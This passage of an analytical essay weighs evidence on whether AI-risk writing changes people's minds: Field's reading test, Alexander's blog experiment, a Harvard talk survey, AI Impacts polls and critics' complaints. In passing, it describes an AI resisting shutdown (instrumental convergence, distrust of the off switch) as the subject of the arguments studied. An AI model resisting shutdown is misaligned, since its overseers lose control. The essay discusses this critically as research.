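Those are high figures for a single conversation, but the question about beliefs didn't cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher could truthfully say yes after only learning that the field of AI alignment exists, or after becoming less worried. The new actions may have been small, since nobody who reported one had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

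People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and Gates wanted more researchers to work on the problem, so a polite interviewee had some reason to say yes. During the interviews themselves, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have done so, and those 24 were only 25% of all 97 interviewees.

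The lack of a control group matters more than usual here because researchers who had never spoken to Gates may also have changed their views in spring 2022. The interviews ended in early March, and in April and May AI laboratories announced several striking models, including PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. To separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of the news, Gates would have had to compare the interviewees' changes in beliefs with those of similar researchers who weren't interviewed.

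### Field's reading test

Field did use a control group. Partway through the survey, software gave each participant one of four passages at random, all short enough to read in about five minutes:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the worries about alignment;
- a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
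- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which avoided the subject of existential risk and served as the control.

Participants then rated the nine statements again, including the one about the off switch. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, so readers can apparently find a passage convincing without changing their answers.

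Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, which a short text does little to disturb. The size of the sample allows another explanation. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Suppose people's changes on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the 65 who read a warning and the 22 who read the control would then have a standard error of

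0.8 × √(1/65 + 1/22) ≈ 0.20.

On that assumption, Field had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the warnings moved the average by about 0.55 points. If they moved it by only 0.2, Field would have missed the effect about four times in five. The test is therefore evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence about a small one. Field also chose the passages to compare different kinds of warning, not to answer the statement about the off switch.

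Gates's results look much more impressive than Field's, perhaps partly because of the format. An interviewer can find out which objection a person holds and answer it, while a passage is the same for everybody. Similarly, in experiments on persuasion by chatbots, a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's attitudes 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. But the measures also differed, since Gates asked people whether they had changed, while Field asked for their opinions twice and compared the answers. Some of Field's readers might also have reported a lasting effect if asked.

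Long discussion doesn't always lead people to agree, either. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to events outside the project, such as the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

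The link Field found between knowing the safety literature and distrusting the off switch is weak evidence that the literature changed minds. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with agreement with the statement about the switch, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. That correlation could also arise without the literature persuading anyone. The distrust may have come first, or a third factor, such as expecting very capable AI soon, may have led people both to read about safety and to distrust the switch. Field's experiment tested directly whether reading changes the answers and found no effect, although five minutes with one passage is very little reading compared with years of following the subject.

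### Experiments with other readers

A much larger test did find an effect. In 2016 Scott Alexander asked each of about 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued for worrying about AI, and the fifth, the control, was about whether people live in a simulation. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, readers' concern rose by an average of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who read about AI risk ended up significantly more concerned than the control group. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. That rise corresponds to about 0.2 on Field's five-point scale, a change that Field's smaller study would usually have missed.

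One of the four essays was Alexander's own draft FAQ, which answered common objections one after another, so its form was closest to the refutations of the simple proposals. It did about as well as the other three. The participants were not typical, since they already read Alexander and 60% knew the subject fairly well. One commenter also suspected that some had raised their scores out of politeness, because the purpose of most of the essays was obvious.

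Soares has tested his own persuasiveness. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and then by questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

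| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, one of the authors was the speaker, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him after hearing him argue that everyone will die. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison. Still, pressure to agree doesn't easily explain by itself why newcomers moved so much more than people who knew the subject well. Newcomers may have been hearing the arguments for the first time, or may have held their opinions more loosely. The "experts" who moved down were only two people, and if moves in either direction were equally likely, both would move down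 a quarter of the time.

The effect is smaller with a less select audience. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a series of informal polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace's survey of AI researchers. In the main poll, each person read one of 11 short arguments. Afterwards 20% raised their estimate of the danger, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the 11 was a dummy, presented as a case that AI might threaten humanity but containing only an argument that AI could contribute a lot to music. It was among the weakest at raising estimates, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling. People's ratings of how compelling an argument is are evidently a poor guide to whether it persuaded them, or even whether they followed it.

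Several results suggest that other arguments persuade people better than the reasoning behind the standard refutations. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates more than arguments about new agents with their own goals. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked how it had affected their concern. The text on literal goals and instrumental convergence, which explains why an AI would try to prevent its own shutdown, scored 1.24 on average, against 1.88 for a story about a gradual loss of control. With 25 readers per text, the difference could be due to chance. Wilson also had no control group, and 20 of the readers were friends and family, so his headline figure, that 79% became more concerned, is weak evidence.

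Machine-learning researchers have their own reasons for disliking this sort of argument. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns had 28 of them rate introductory materials on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and repeatedly complained that the other materials were philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence. But the study measured how much they liked and agreed with the readings, not whether the readings changed their minds. One commenter pointed out that the favourite, a series of posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, barely mentions alignment, so an article on an unrelated subject might have scored even higher.

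Campaigners measure success differently, by whether people will act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They conclude that "logic-based arguments" about existential risk have failed to ignite the public imagination. Their test supports the narrower claim that other themes mobilise people better. It can't show how worried the public would be if nobody had made those arguments, and the paper also cites polls in which about 60% of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

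If risk writers chose these refutations to persuade people, they chose badly. The measured effects are mostly small. They are clearest among people who are new to the subject or already friendly to the writer, and there is little sign of them among the experts the refutations were supposed to embarrass.

### What critics say the refutations cost

Some critics allege that the refutations did harm even where they failed to persuade. One common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by showing headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The experiments used headlines rather than refutations, but no one has produced evidence this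 good for the complaints that bear more closely on the simple proposals.

The complaint that refuting weak proposals flatters people who already agree has some indirect support. Before Soares's talk at Harvard, 93% of the people in the comparison already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. After the talk, the share who were very or completely confident of their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. A critic could say that an hour is too short to justify so much more confidence about the fate of humanity, and the survey results don't show which interpretation is right. Nobody seems to have measured whether refuting a weak proposal in particular makes believers more sure of their views.

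Whether writing is condescending is mostly a matter of impression. Collier, a well-read critic, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book "marginally less condescending" than their earlier work in the review *More Was Possible*. Better evidence comes from a reader in Alexander's experiment. She was given an essay in which Lyle Cantor describes a machine that maximises paperclips, then assumes the reader will object that such a clever machine would see how stupid its goal was. She had never thought that, so she felt patronised and stopped reading at that point.

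Cantor replied in the comments that he had expected the vast majority of readers to raise the objection, and that answering it might work well on those who did. He also agreed that telling readers what they think was probably "a habit worth breaking". A writer who refutes a naive view takes this risk by attributing it to "you", whether or not other people hold it. But this complaint came from one reader, and others in the same comments liked the FAQ because it dealt with newcomers' concerns. The researchers who read for Gates and Burns did not list condescension among their recurring complaints.

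Risk writers disagree about tone. According to Astral Codex Ten, moderate writers think caution keeps academics and officials listening, while Yudkowsky's institute thinks the public is tired of careful messages and would respond to a blunt one. Each side believes the style it already prefers is also more persuasive. An experiment could settle this by giving similar readers the same argument in both tones.

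Critics have a stronger case when they say that popular works neglect harder objections, because anyone can check the texts. A reader could accept every refutation of unplugging an AI, boxing it or giving it rules and still be unable to answer the questions Lawfare raises about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as how hard alignment is. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Mechanize is an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so it has a stake in the dispute, but its description of the book is easy to check. The charge is much weaker against the technical literature, where Soares and his colleagues answered LeCun's kind of safeguard years before he proposed it.

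Leaving out objections may also make an argument more persuasive. In its first, small poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger while only 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it. A writer who only wants to persuade therefore has a reason to omit good objections, though this doesn't prove that any risk writer did so for that reason. One reader of the poll suggested printing a reply under each counterargument to see whether the arguments regained their effect. That would be close to a direct test of refutation, but AI Impacts did not report trying it.
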